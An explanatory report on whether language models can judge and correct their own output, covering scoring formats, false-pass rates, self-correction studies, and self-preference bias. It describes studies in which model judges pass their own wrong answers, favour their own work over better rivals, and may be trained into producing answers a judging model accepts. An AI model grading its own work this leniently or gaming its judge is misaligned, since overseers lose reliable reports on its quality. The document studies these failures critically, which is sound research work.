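# Can a language model's judgement of its own output be trusted? Self-feedback, scoring by dimension, and panels of judges

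## What does it mean for a model to judge its own output?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People can describe almost any task to it in words, including assessing text, such as grading an essay or checking whether an answer is correct. A model that assesses text is called a judge, and the model that wrote the text is the generator. When one model does both jobs, its score, verdict or criticism is self-feedback. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for a cycle in which a model evaluates its output and then updates the output or itself. This report uses the narrower meaning because the rest of the cycle depends on the evaluation.

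The practice took shape in 2022 and 2023. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and revise its own answers to harmful requests. They then had a model pick the better of two answers according to a written principle, and trained the final assistant on those picks instead of on human labels for harmlessness. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used no training. They had one model write an output, comment on it and rewrite it for up to four rounds, which improved results on seven tasks by about 20 percentage points on average. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers with those of 58 human raters, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of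 the time. The use of model judges then spread faster than the practice of checking them. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of language-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model as judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

### One answer, three formats

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) a healthy adult can take. A model replies that the usual dose is 500 mg to 1 g every four to six hours, up to 6 g in 24 hours, and that the user should check whether other medicines also contain paracetamol. The advice is clear and sensible except for the daily limit, which is usually 4 g. Taking more than that can damage the liver.

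In direct scoring, the judge receives the question, the answer and an instruction such as "rate the accuracy and helpfulness of this answer from 1 to 10", and returns a score, often with a short explanation. A judge that overlooks the error might return 9, while one that catches it might return 2 or 6, because the instruction doesn't specify how much one dangerous number should count against otherwise good advice. Someone who sees only the 6 can't tell what was wrong with the answer.

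Pairwise comparison adds a second answer, perhaps one line giving the limit as 4 g a day, and the judge returns A, B or a tie. This suits cases where the difference between two answers is easier to see than the absolute quality of either. But the verdict is only relative, so if both answers gave 6 g, one of them could still win. The order of the answers can also sway the result, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when both runs agreed. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of models. Comparing 12 models with each other takes 66 pairs per question, or 132 runs with the swap.

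Checklist grading replaces the overall verdict with separate yes/no criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, call it rubric-based evaluation. Their prompt gives the judge a conversation and a criterion, and asks for a small structured record with one field, which is true only if the answer meets every part of the criterion. For the paracetamol answer the results might be:

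- States how long to wait between doses: true.
- Warns about other medicines that contain paracetamol: true.
- Gives a limit of 4 g in 24 hours: false.

A program then adds up the results. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 such criteria, also gives each criterion a weight that the judge does not see. Some criteria are negative, such as "recommends more than the safe daily dose", and an answer loses points for meeting them.

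The third criterion in the list is especially useful because it states the correct figure, 4 g. If it had read "the dosing information is accurate", the judge would have had to supply that figure from its own knowledge, as in direct scoring. A checklist can therefore give the judge outside knowledge, but only what its writer includes.

Scoring answers separately and comparing them side by side can give different results. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet not prefer the first when it compares them directly. It may even prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

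### Four uses of self-feedback

Developers put these verdicts to different uses, and the same mistake does different damage in each.

The most visible use is revision, in which the model criticises its draft and then rewrites it, as in Self-Refine. If the criticism misses the 6 g limit, the rewrite will probably keep it, even if the prose improves. Software agents now routinely do something similar. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents that operate a computer through typed commands tried to verify a finished candidate solution 99.53% of the time on average.

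A model can also generate several answers and pick one. Suppose four of its five answers give the correct limit, 4 g, and one gives 6 g. Choosing at random would be right 80% of the time, so using self-feedback to choose is worthwhile only if it is right more often. It cannot help if every answer contains the error.

When a judge grades the answers in a benchmark, the benchmark averages thousands of its verdicts into one score for each model tested. Random errors partly cancel out in that average, but a consistent bias, such as a judge's tendency to favour its own output, does not.

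A judge's mistakes matter even more when its judgements are used for training. In Constitutional AI, the judge's choices between pairs of answers trained a preference model, a second model that scores any answer, and that score became the reward for the assistant. This kind of training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so if the judge passed the 6 g answer, the generator would learn to repeat it.

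### Consistency, accuracy and bias

A judge can be good in one respect and bad in another, so it helps to keep three properties apart.

Consistency is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same item again. If it grades 100 answers twice and 93 verdicts match, its consistency is 93%. Consistency is easy to measure because you don't need to know the right verdicts. It depends partly on how much randomness the judge's settings allow. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time with randomness turned off, and as little as 70% of the time at a common higher setting.

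Accuracy is how often the judge's verdicts match reference labels, which are the verdicts that evaluators treat as correct. These labels come from a test program, an answer key or human raters. An accuracy figure is only as reliable as the labels behind it, and human labels vary a great deal in quality. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters scored 300 responses, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three raters assessed how comprehensive a model's legal reasoning was, and their agreement was only 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three model judges in that study agreed with each other much more (0.41), but their scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The study concludes that the judges follow a shared model pattern rather than human judgement.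 This may be right, but some of the gap could come from the labels, since the human raters agreed so little.

Bias is a lean in the errors. Imagine 100 medical answers, of which 80 are correct and 20 contain an error, and three judges:

| | Correct answers failed (of 80) | Wrong answers passed (of 20) | Accuracy | False-pass rate | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 5 | 5 | 90% | 25% | 80% |
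| Judge B | 0 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Judge C | 0 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Judges A and B are equally accurate, but A's errors cancel out, giving the true pass rate of 80%, while B's all favour the generator, giving 90%. Judge C passes everything, including the 6 g answer, and is still 80% accurate because 80% of the answers are right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance: κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). For Judge C, observed and expected agreement are both 0.8, so kappa is zero. Norman and colleagues calculate that a judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat questions, has a kappa of only about 0.48.

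The false-pass rate is the share of truly failing outputs, or criteria, that a judge marks as passed. It is the most important number for self-feedback, because the purpose of checking is to catch bad answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that its effect on a reported score depends on how many answers are bad. If only 20 of the 100 answers were correct, Judge B's 50% false-pass rate would lead to a reported pass rate of 60%.

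Real judges do differ in this way. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked ten models to mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions, giving them the correct answer each time, and the models' average accuracy was 96.5%. The researchers also measured leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are false passes (50% for Judge A, 100% for Judge B). Changing the judge's design barely affected accuracy, but more detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Because the judges made so few errors, the exact leniency figures are somewhat uncertain.

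A consistency test would detect none of this, because judges A, B and C could each repeat every verdict on a second run and score 100%. Norman and colleagues describe an extreme case in pairwise comparison, a judge that always picks the first answer. If the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, this judge is 100% consistent but only 50% accurate, which is no better than chance. Two of the 21 judges they tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a milder but still marked position bias, even though both scored above 0.95 for repeatability. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

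Liang and colleagues hypothesize that consistency is "(almost) correctness". This is plausible when a model's errors vary. If the model answers a question ten times and its wrong answers all differ, the most common answer is probably correct. But checking for consistency won't catch an error that the model makes every time.

### The case for self-feedback and the case against

Using a model as a judge is cheap and fast. Norman and colleagues list prices of $0.15 to $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input for their judges in April 2026. At 1,000 tokens per item, that pays for reading 1,000 answers, and the verdicts arrive in minutes. By comparison, Vaugrante and Hagendorff paid human raters about £9.95 an hour and used 10 to 15 of them per sentence. Developers can also write a model's criteria in plain language. Bai and colleagues used around ten principles, whereas training on human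 feedback typically takes tens of thousands of labels. They could change the goal by rewriting a sentence instead of collecting new labels.

The deeper argument for self-feedback is the hypothesis that checking an answer is easier than producing it, so a model's second look adds information. Solving an equation can take many steps, for example, while checking a solution takes one substitution. Something similar may hold for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight small open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they also retained the ability to recognise answers better than the ability to produce them.

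Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare generating and checking an answer to recalling and recognising a name. They argue that a model that always writes its most probable answer has its highest generation confidence in that answer, so it could never find a mistake by consulting the same confidence again. But the model can also read the finished answer as a whole and test whether it fits the question, which is a different computation. This check did add information in their experiment, where Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, confirmed 98% of its correct trivia answers and rejected about a third of its wrong ones.

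It also passed the other 68%. This high false-pass rate fits the rival hypothesis that the gap in knowledge that caused an error may also hide it. If the generator wrote 6 g because it learned the wrong limit in training, the judge has the same wrong limit. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) raises this concern even for judges that are only from the same model family as the generator, since related models often share training data and blind spots. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. When checking their own answers, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. When the researchers hid a wrong answer and had the model solve the question again, it made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shortcut like substituting a solution into an equation,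 since checking which lung shows a shadow means reading the scan again.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to simple maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, including at least one question it could solve when asked separately. Showing it a solution it had worked out independently cut the failures to 3 of 20. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a judge can be misled by a wrong answer even when it can solve the question itself. Davidson and colleagues replaced one invented fact with another and found that the models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A model judging medical answers with this flaw could accept a dose that current guidance has withdrawn.

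Most of these tests used small or old models, and judges have improved. On JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct, Norman and colleagues measured 66.7% accuracy for GPT-4o (2024) and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026). But those judges compared answers from a fixed benchmark, so the results don't directly test the second hypothesis, which is about a model's own errors.

Both hypotheses are testable. If checking adds information, a model should pass its correct answers much more often than its wrong ones. If shared gaps hide errors, it should pass its own wrong answers more often than equally wrong answers from other models. Both could hold for the same model on different questions. If the model that wrote 6 g would write 4 g on most other attempts, the error was a slip, and the model has a fair chance of catching it on a second look. If it writes 6 g every time, it will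 probably approve that answer when it checks.

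## Can a model find and correct its own errors?

In intrinsic self-correction, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer without outside help, such as an answer key, search results, a test program or human comments, at any stage. In some versions, the model skips the written criticism and just checks its answer, then keeps or changes it.

Self-correction helps only if the model recognises its wrong answers and finds better ones. The model also has to leave its right answers alone, which matters more than it may seem.

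### The arithmetic of a second look

Let a be the share of answers that are right the first time, b the chance that revision spoils a right answer, and c the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Then:

new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a model's initial accuracy is a = 0.80, and revision spoils a fraction b = 0.05 of its right answers and fixes a fraction c = 0.15 of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, revision spoils 4 of the 80 right ones and fixes 3 of the 20 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 79%. The model fixes wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones, but it starts with four times as many right answers. To break even, c has to equal ab / (1 − a), which is 0.20 here.

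The break-even value rises steeply as the model gets more accurate. With b still at 0.05, a model that is right half the time needs to fix 5% of its wrong answers to break even, while a model that is right 95% of the time needs to fix 95% of them.

The false-pass rate limits c, because a model normally keeps an answer it has passed. But revision can still raise accuracy when that rate is high, as long as the model rarely rejects right answers. In the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B rejected about 2% of its right answers and 32% of its wrong ones. If it started at 80% accuracy and replaced every answer it rejected, b would be 0.02 even if all the right answers it rejected became wrong. The break-even value of c would then be 0.08, so the model would need to correct only a quarter of the wrong answers it rejected.

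### Early successes and the answer key

By 2023 several papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of these gains depended on the answer key. In those experiments, the model stopped revising as soon as its answer matched the key. This makes b zero, so accuracy cannot fall. On multiple-choice questions, even switching answers at random would raise accuracy.

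When Huang and colleagues used an answer key to decide when GPT-3.5 should stop revising its answers, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. When the model had to decide for itself, its accuracy fell to 41.8% after two rounds. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5 gained 8.4 points with the key and lost 1.2 without it. GPT-4, also without the key, fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of the same problems.

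Huang and colleagues raised two further objections, and both still apply to newer work. The first is that a single round of self-correction takes three calls to the model, which could instead produce three independent answers for a majority vote. They compared majority voting with a related method, in which copies of GPT-3.5 debate each other's answers. When each method used nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and majority voting scored 88.2%.

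The other objection is that an unclear first prompt can make revision look more useful than it is. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text using every word on a list, and revision raised its score from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues found that the feedback prompt stated this requirement more clearly than the first prompt did. When they put the full requirement into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

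Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and reached a similar conclusion. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to the method, such as questions whose answer is a list, where the model can check each item separately. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback or after training on large numbers of corrections. They identified the feedback, rather than the rewriting, as the main bottleneck.

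### Which tasks gain and which lose

More recent results are better, at least on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks where reviewing an answer seemed likely to help. The clearest gains came on Boolean satisfiability, where the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. On average, revision removed about two thirds of the errors.

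Results were mixed on the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about a point or less, while the other three models gained between 1 and 6 points. Averaged over the models, these BBEH tasks gained or lost the most:

| Task | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (working out who has what from clues) | +16.2 |
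| Web of lies (working out who is telling the truth) | +13.4 |
| Time arithmetic | +12.7 |
| Object counting | +10.1 |
| Geometric shapes | −2.1 |
| Sports questions | −2.5 |
| Sarcasm detection | −3.4 |
| Movie recommendation | −4.3 |

Some answers, such as movie recommendations, can't be confirmed by calculation. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy each task's answers are to verify, and these ratings correlated with the gains from self-feedback (0.65, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking). This fits the idea that self-feedback works when checking is easier than solving.

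Easy checking can't fully explain the gains, though, because the largest was on zebra puzzles, which had a verifiability rating of only 36 out of 100. For BBEH questions without answer options, the first prompt asked for just a short string or number, while the later prompts called for a critique and then reasoning. Some of the gain may come from this extra room to reason, so the objection about weak first prompts applies here too. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare revision with a majority vote over the same number of calls. The satisfiability result is harder to explain in these ways, because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its right answers to wrong ones, whereas a model solving each problem afresh would probably have lost a few.

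The same model did badly in Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. When asked to reconsider its clue, it replaced the clue on 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. There was no clear standard for a good clue, so the request to reconsider seems to have worked as a request for a different one.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured b and c across 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage. It did so in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. The following four cases, with rates calculated from the two studies' counts and percentages, show how much the starting accuracy matters:

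| Model and task | Right at first (a) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Wrong answers fixed (c) | Change (points) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | +18.0 | Stav and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | −0.5 | Stav and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19% | 35% | +25.5 | Zhang |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5% | 35% | −1.1 | Zhang |

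The two Llama models fixed the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Yet the larger model lost accuracy, while the smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 25.5 points. If the smaller model had started at 80% with the same b and c, revision would have lowered its accuracy by about 8 points. Its actual starting score is unusually low for that model on grade-school maths, so here too the first prompt may have left it little room to work through the problems.

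An unchanged score can also mislead. OLMo-3-7B answered 533 of 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly both before and after revision. Zhang traced this to the checking step, in which the model had to reply "keep" or "change". It never clearly replied "change", and the software kept the original answer whenever the reply was unclear, so all 786 wrong answers remained.

The wording of the revision request also affects how many answers a model fixes and how many it spoils. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision prompts for the same first answers on BoolQ. All five prompts lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts that pushed harder for a new answer spoiled more answers than they fixed.

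One remedy is to revise only when the first answer looks doubtful. Zhang trained a small classifier, called a gate, to decide when to revise, using signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder 30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the gate left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory, because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every gate was tested on fresh data.

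### Finding errors and fixing them

A low c can mean that the model misses its errors, or that it notices them but can't correct them. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, distinguished these cases. They gave five models from 2024 and early 2025 a maths question and an answer, and asked which of four lines of reasoning led to that answer. The models then saw their choice and could change it.

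The models changed wrong choices roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Yet their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o's fell from 80.1% to 78.7%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 94.8% to 95.3%. This was partly because the models struggled to replace wrong choices with right ones. When the researchers told them that a choice was wrong, they found the right one only 17% to 41% of the time. Picking at random from the other three options would succeed 33% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, both at 17%, did worse than chance, perhaps because they often went back to the choice they had just been told was wrong.

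On a more subjective task, the models had trouble detecting their errors too. They had to guess from the text of a movie review what score, from 1 to 10, the reviewer had given. Revision increased the squared error of all five models by 5% to 29%, and they changed good guesses almost as readily as bad ones. The prompt had asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. A more neutral prompt reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

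Tao and colleagues explain these failures with an argument from information theory that revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer if no new information comes in from outside. This holds only for an ideal reasoner, which would have drawn everything it could from the question the first time. The human participants in the same experiment also received no new information, yet their average accuracy on the maths task rose from 83% to 88%. Models also improved on satisfiability, where the formula contains everything needed to check a solution. In these cases, a second pass adds more work on the same information, which can help whenever the first pass left some of that work undone.

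### The same error under another role

Models often correct a mistake in someone else's text but overlook the same mistake in their own. Tsui (2025) named this the self-correction blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench*. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), Tsui also found that adding the word "Wait" could prompt models to correct their own mistakes.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the cause lies in how chat software labels each passage it gives a model with a role, such as the user, the model itself or an outside tool. To test this, they planted a false step in a model's own reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated exactly the same text, labelled instead as a user's message, a calculator's output or a block of stored memory.

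Changing the label greatly increased how often models flagged errors. Llama 3.3 70B flagged none of 30 planted maths errors in its own reasoning, but flagged 26 of them when the text also appeared as stored memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93%. At least one new label produced a statistically significant increase in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, and the largest increase in each of those 10 was between 23 and 93 percentage points.

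The memory label did more than draw attention to the false step. Repeating the step to Qwen2.5 72B inside the model's own reasoning raised the flagging rate by only 6.7 points. With three prompts warning that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, the model flagged between 0% and 23% of the errors, compared with 70% under the memory label.

The result suggests that some false passes come from how a model handles its own text and not from missing knowledge. But the errors were planted and didn't come from gaps in the models' knowledge, which a new label can't fill. The researchers also kept only tasks where the model had failed to correct the planted error unprompted, so the percentages don't show how often models miss errors in normal use.

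Flagging more errors didn't significantly improve the final answers. The models had often worked out the right value and carried on without mentioning the false step. That does no harm in revision, but a grader's only output is its verdict, so an error it works around without reporting is still a false pass. Presenting an output to the judge as someone else's text is therefore worth trying, though Chen and colleagues tested single steps in a chain of reasoning, not the grading of finished answers.

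### When self-feedback is repeated

Self-Refine and similar methods repeat the cycle of feedback and revision, so a faulty judge can make the output worse more than once. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models translate sentences, then criticise and revise the translations over ten rounds. A new version replaced the previous one only if the model scored it higher. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation, and the researchers defined bias as the model's average score minus the true average.

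A graduate student scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from each of three models before the first revision and after the tenth. GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the quality of the translations didn't measurably improve. By another automatic measure, the texts did become more fluent and easier to understand.

In one example, the original sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4 first wrote "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which reverses the meaning, and both the human rater and GPT-4 scored it −11. After two revisions, the sentence began with "Presently" and called the animals "non-diabetic rats", but still said they had developed diabetes. The human score stayed at −11, while GPT-4's score rose to 0.

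Choosing among many candidates had a similar effect. Llama 2 7B's bias was 8.8 when it scored a single translation of its own and 20.9 when it picked the best of 32. Some of this increase is a statistical effect of picking the highest score. If a judge's scores contain random errors, the top-scoring candidate will often be one that the judge happened to overrate, and that error tends to grow with the number of candidates. Growing bias therefore doesn't prove that a model favours its own work over a rival's, which needs a different test.

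All of these models are old, and Xu and colleagues already saw some improvement with size. The bias of Llama 2 70B levelled off after about five rounds, while that of the two smaller versions kept growing. A judge that makes smaller errors reduces the selection effect but doesn't eliminate it.

### Training on uncertain self-judgements

In training, a wrong verdict changes the model itself. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, propose a method called COSE that gives uncertain verdicts less influence. One model plays four roles: it invents a question, rates whether the question is sound, answers it and grades the answer. The grade then serves as the reward. COSE multiplies the effect of each graded answer by a weight:

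weight = v × c₁ × c₂, kept between 0.1 and 1

Here v is the question's quality rating, c₁ is the model's confidence when it rated the question, and c₂ is its confidence when it graded the answer. COSE computes confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens while writing its feedback, rather than asking the model how confident it is. For each token of feedback, confidence is close to 1 if nearly all the probability was on one option and 0 if it was spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. COSE averages these values over all the tokens in the feedback.

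Wei and colleagues illustrate the method with a 240-litre tank that fills at 12 litres a minute and leaks 4. The net rate is 8 litres a minute, so the tank takes 30 minutes to fill, but the model divided by 12 and answered 20. When it judged its own answer, it gave a grade of 0.55 out of 1. The answer's weight came to 0.51 × 0.62 × 0.31 = 0.098, which COSE raised to the minimum of 0.1. A correct answer to an easier question got a weight of 0.67, giving it almost seven times as much influence.

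A model can be confident and wrong, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, and COSE would then train on the wrong verdict at close to full strength. The formula may also react too little to doubt about the verdict. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a model split evenly between "correct" and "incorrect" would still have a confidence of about 0.94 at that word.

COSE's reported gains are very large on benchmarks graded by another language model, but much smaller on those graded by test programs. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, COSE raised average accuracy from 46.6% to 86.5% on ten general reasoning benchmarks and from 53.6% to 79.6% on five maths benchmarks. GPT-4.1 nano graded these answers, using reference answers where they existed. On four coding benchmarks, where test programs graded the code, average accuracy rose only from 44.1% to 48.3%.

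Wei and colleagues argue that COSE helps less on code because feedback there is already more reliable. That may be part of the reason. But the small model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, rose from 30% to 83%, a surprising result for a model of that size. Training on a model's verdicts may also have taught it to write answers that the judging model accepts. Comparing its chosen letters with the answer key would help to distinguish this effect from real learning.

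The weighting seems to matter. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B without it, accuracy fell by 10.4 points on maths and by 3.2 points on code, where no model judge was involved in the final scoring. These drops don't show how much of the benefit came from confidence alone, because the weight includes the question's quality rating as well as the two confidence values.

### Self-assessment from users' reactions

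A model could also learn how far to trust itself from the way users react to its answers. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LADDER* with 18 models and simulated users. In each session, a model attempted 50 multiple-choice questions from 20 subjects, and another program played a user who commented on each answer. The user was an expert in three subjects, where it was told to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones. In other subjects, it sometimes accepted wrong answers. The model then read the session history and estimated its own accuracy in each subject.

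The researchers compared these estimates with ones the same model gave without seeing any history. Reading the history made the estimates worse for 15 of the 18 models. On a scale where 1 means that every estimate is exact, GPT-5.5 fell only from 0.858 to 0.844, but GLM-5 fell from 0.904 to 0.568. The history should have helped, because the researchers scored the estimates against the same answers that the history recorded.

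When Yin and colleagues supplied the true accuracy for each subject, all 18 models reported it exactly. Most of the difficulty lay in the feedback. In a separate test with a label for every answer, GPT-5.5 scored 0.989 when all the labels were right and 0.715 when 30% of them were wrong. Missing feedback lowered scores more than wrong feedback did. With each model's sessions pooled, counting the users' positive and negative reactions scored 0.852 on average. Correcting every wrong reaction raised this only to 0.886, and the rest of the gap came from answers that drew no clear reaction.

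Real users may behave differently from simulated ones, but they also often accept wrong answers or say nothing. If a user thanks the model for the 6 g answer, that does not confirm the answer is correct.

### What running the code adds

The difference between a model's own feedback and outside signals is clearest in programming. When a program fails a test, the model can learn which input caused the failure and what the program returned. Kamoi and colleagues count this as a fair form of self-correction, because running code doesn't directly help a model write a better first draft. A search engine could help with the first draft, so if a model may search only while revising, some of the improvement would have been available from the start.

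GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved their translations when they received outside feedback in a second version of Xu and colleagues' experiment. A separate evaluator compared each translation with a reference and marked the place, type and severity of the errors, without giving corrections. GPT-4 started from the same sentence about the diabetic rats, and within two revisions the sentence described mice that "were diabetic" and no longer are. The human score rose from −11 to −1. GPT-4 had been able to fix the errors, but had not identified them in its own feedback.

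Such comparisons show that a model can use good feedback, but not that it can produce it. If a model repairs a program after a failed test, the test found the error, and the model might or might not have found it alone. Poor judgement also doesn't explain the whole gap between outside feedback and self-feedback, because a failed test or a marked error helps the model locate the problem as well as showing that there is one.

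Tao and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the verdict. In one version of their maths task, they told the model only whether its choice was right or wrong. Accuracy was between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o) higher than with unaided revision, which is roughly how much perfect judgement would have helped these models in a single revision. The gain was modest, partly because the models were so often unable to find the right choice even when they knew that theirs was wrong.

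Reliable outside signals don't guarantee better training either. Wei and colleagues compared COSE with AZR, which trains a model on the results of running Python programs. On code, AZR scored higher for two of the four models, by 1.9 points on Llama 3.2 3B and 0.6 on Qwen3-4B, and COSE scored higher for the other two. The two methods also train models on different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

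Testing a program is also only as reliable as the tests. Software agents often write their own, so the result again depends on the model's judgement. If the model has misunderstood the task, it may write a program and a test that share the misunderstanding, and the program will pass.

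## How much do models favour their own work?

Suppose a model compares 100 of its own answers with a rival's and prefers its own 74 times. This could be favouritism, or its answers could have been better in those 74 pairs. A strong model should prefer its own work more often than a weak one does. To measure self-preference, researchers therefore have to know how often the judge should have chosen its own answers. They also have to know how often it would have made the same mistakes about answers it didn't write, which the early studies left out.

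### Model preferences and human preferences

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested three models on news summaries from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail collections. Each model compared its own summary of an article with one by another model or a person and picked the better one. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each choice and averaged the results over both orders of presentation. A score of 0.5 means the model had no overall preference for its own summaries.

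GPT-4 scored 0.705 for self-preference on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5 scored 0.582 and 0.431, and Llama 2 7B stayed close to 0.5 on both. Twenty people also compared the models' summaries. They preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, so GPT-4's preference for its own summaries looked out of proportion to the difference in quality.

The comparison is unclear for two reasons. GPT-4's scores include pairs with a human-written summary, where all three models preferred their own work most strongly, but the human raters compared only the models' summaries. A win rate of about 60% is also ambiguous. GPT-4's summary may have been better in 60% of the pairs, or slightly better in nearly all of them, with the raters noticing only some of the time. In the second case, a judge that chose GPT-4's summary 90% of the time would be right.

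Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for the summaries' true quality. As indirect evidence of bias, they note that when two models judged each other's summaries against their own, their self-preference scores added up to more than 1. Two fair and accurate judges would total exactly 1, because only one summary in each pair can be better. But a bad judge can push the sum above 1 without favouring itself. If GPT-4's summaries are better 60% of the time and it always picks the better one, it scores 0.6. If Llama 2 guesses, it scores 0.5, and the sum is 1.1. Llama 2 was a very poor judge, since it reversed 89% of its choices when the order of the summaries changed, compared with 25% for GPT-4.

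### Counting only undeserved votes

Two studies introduced a standard of quality for each pair of answers. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with open-ended tasks, such as translation, and used "gold judgments" from other models as a stand-in for true quality. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) needed no stand-in because they used maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where an answer key or a test program can settle which answer is right. They call a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate when that answer is better and harmful when it is worse.

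Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and most of this preference was legitimate. But when a stronger model got an answer wrong, it was more likely than a weaker one to prefer that answer to another model's correct one.

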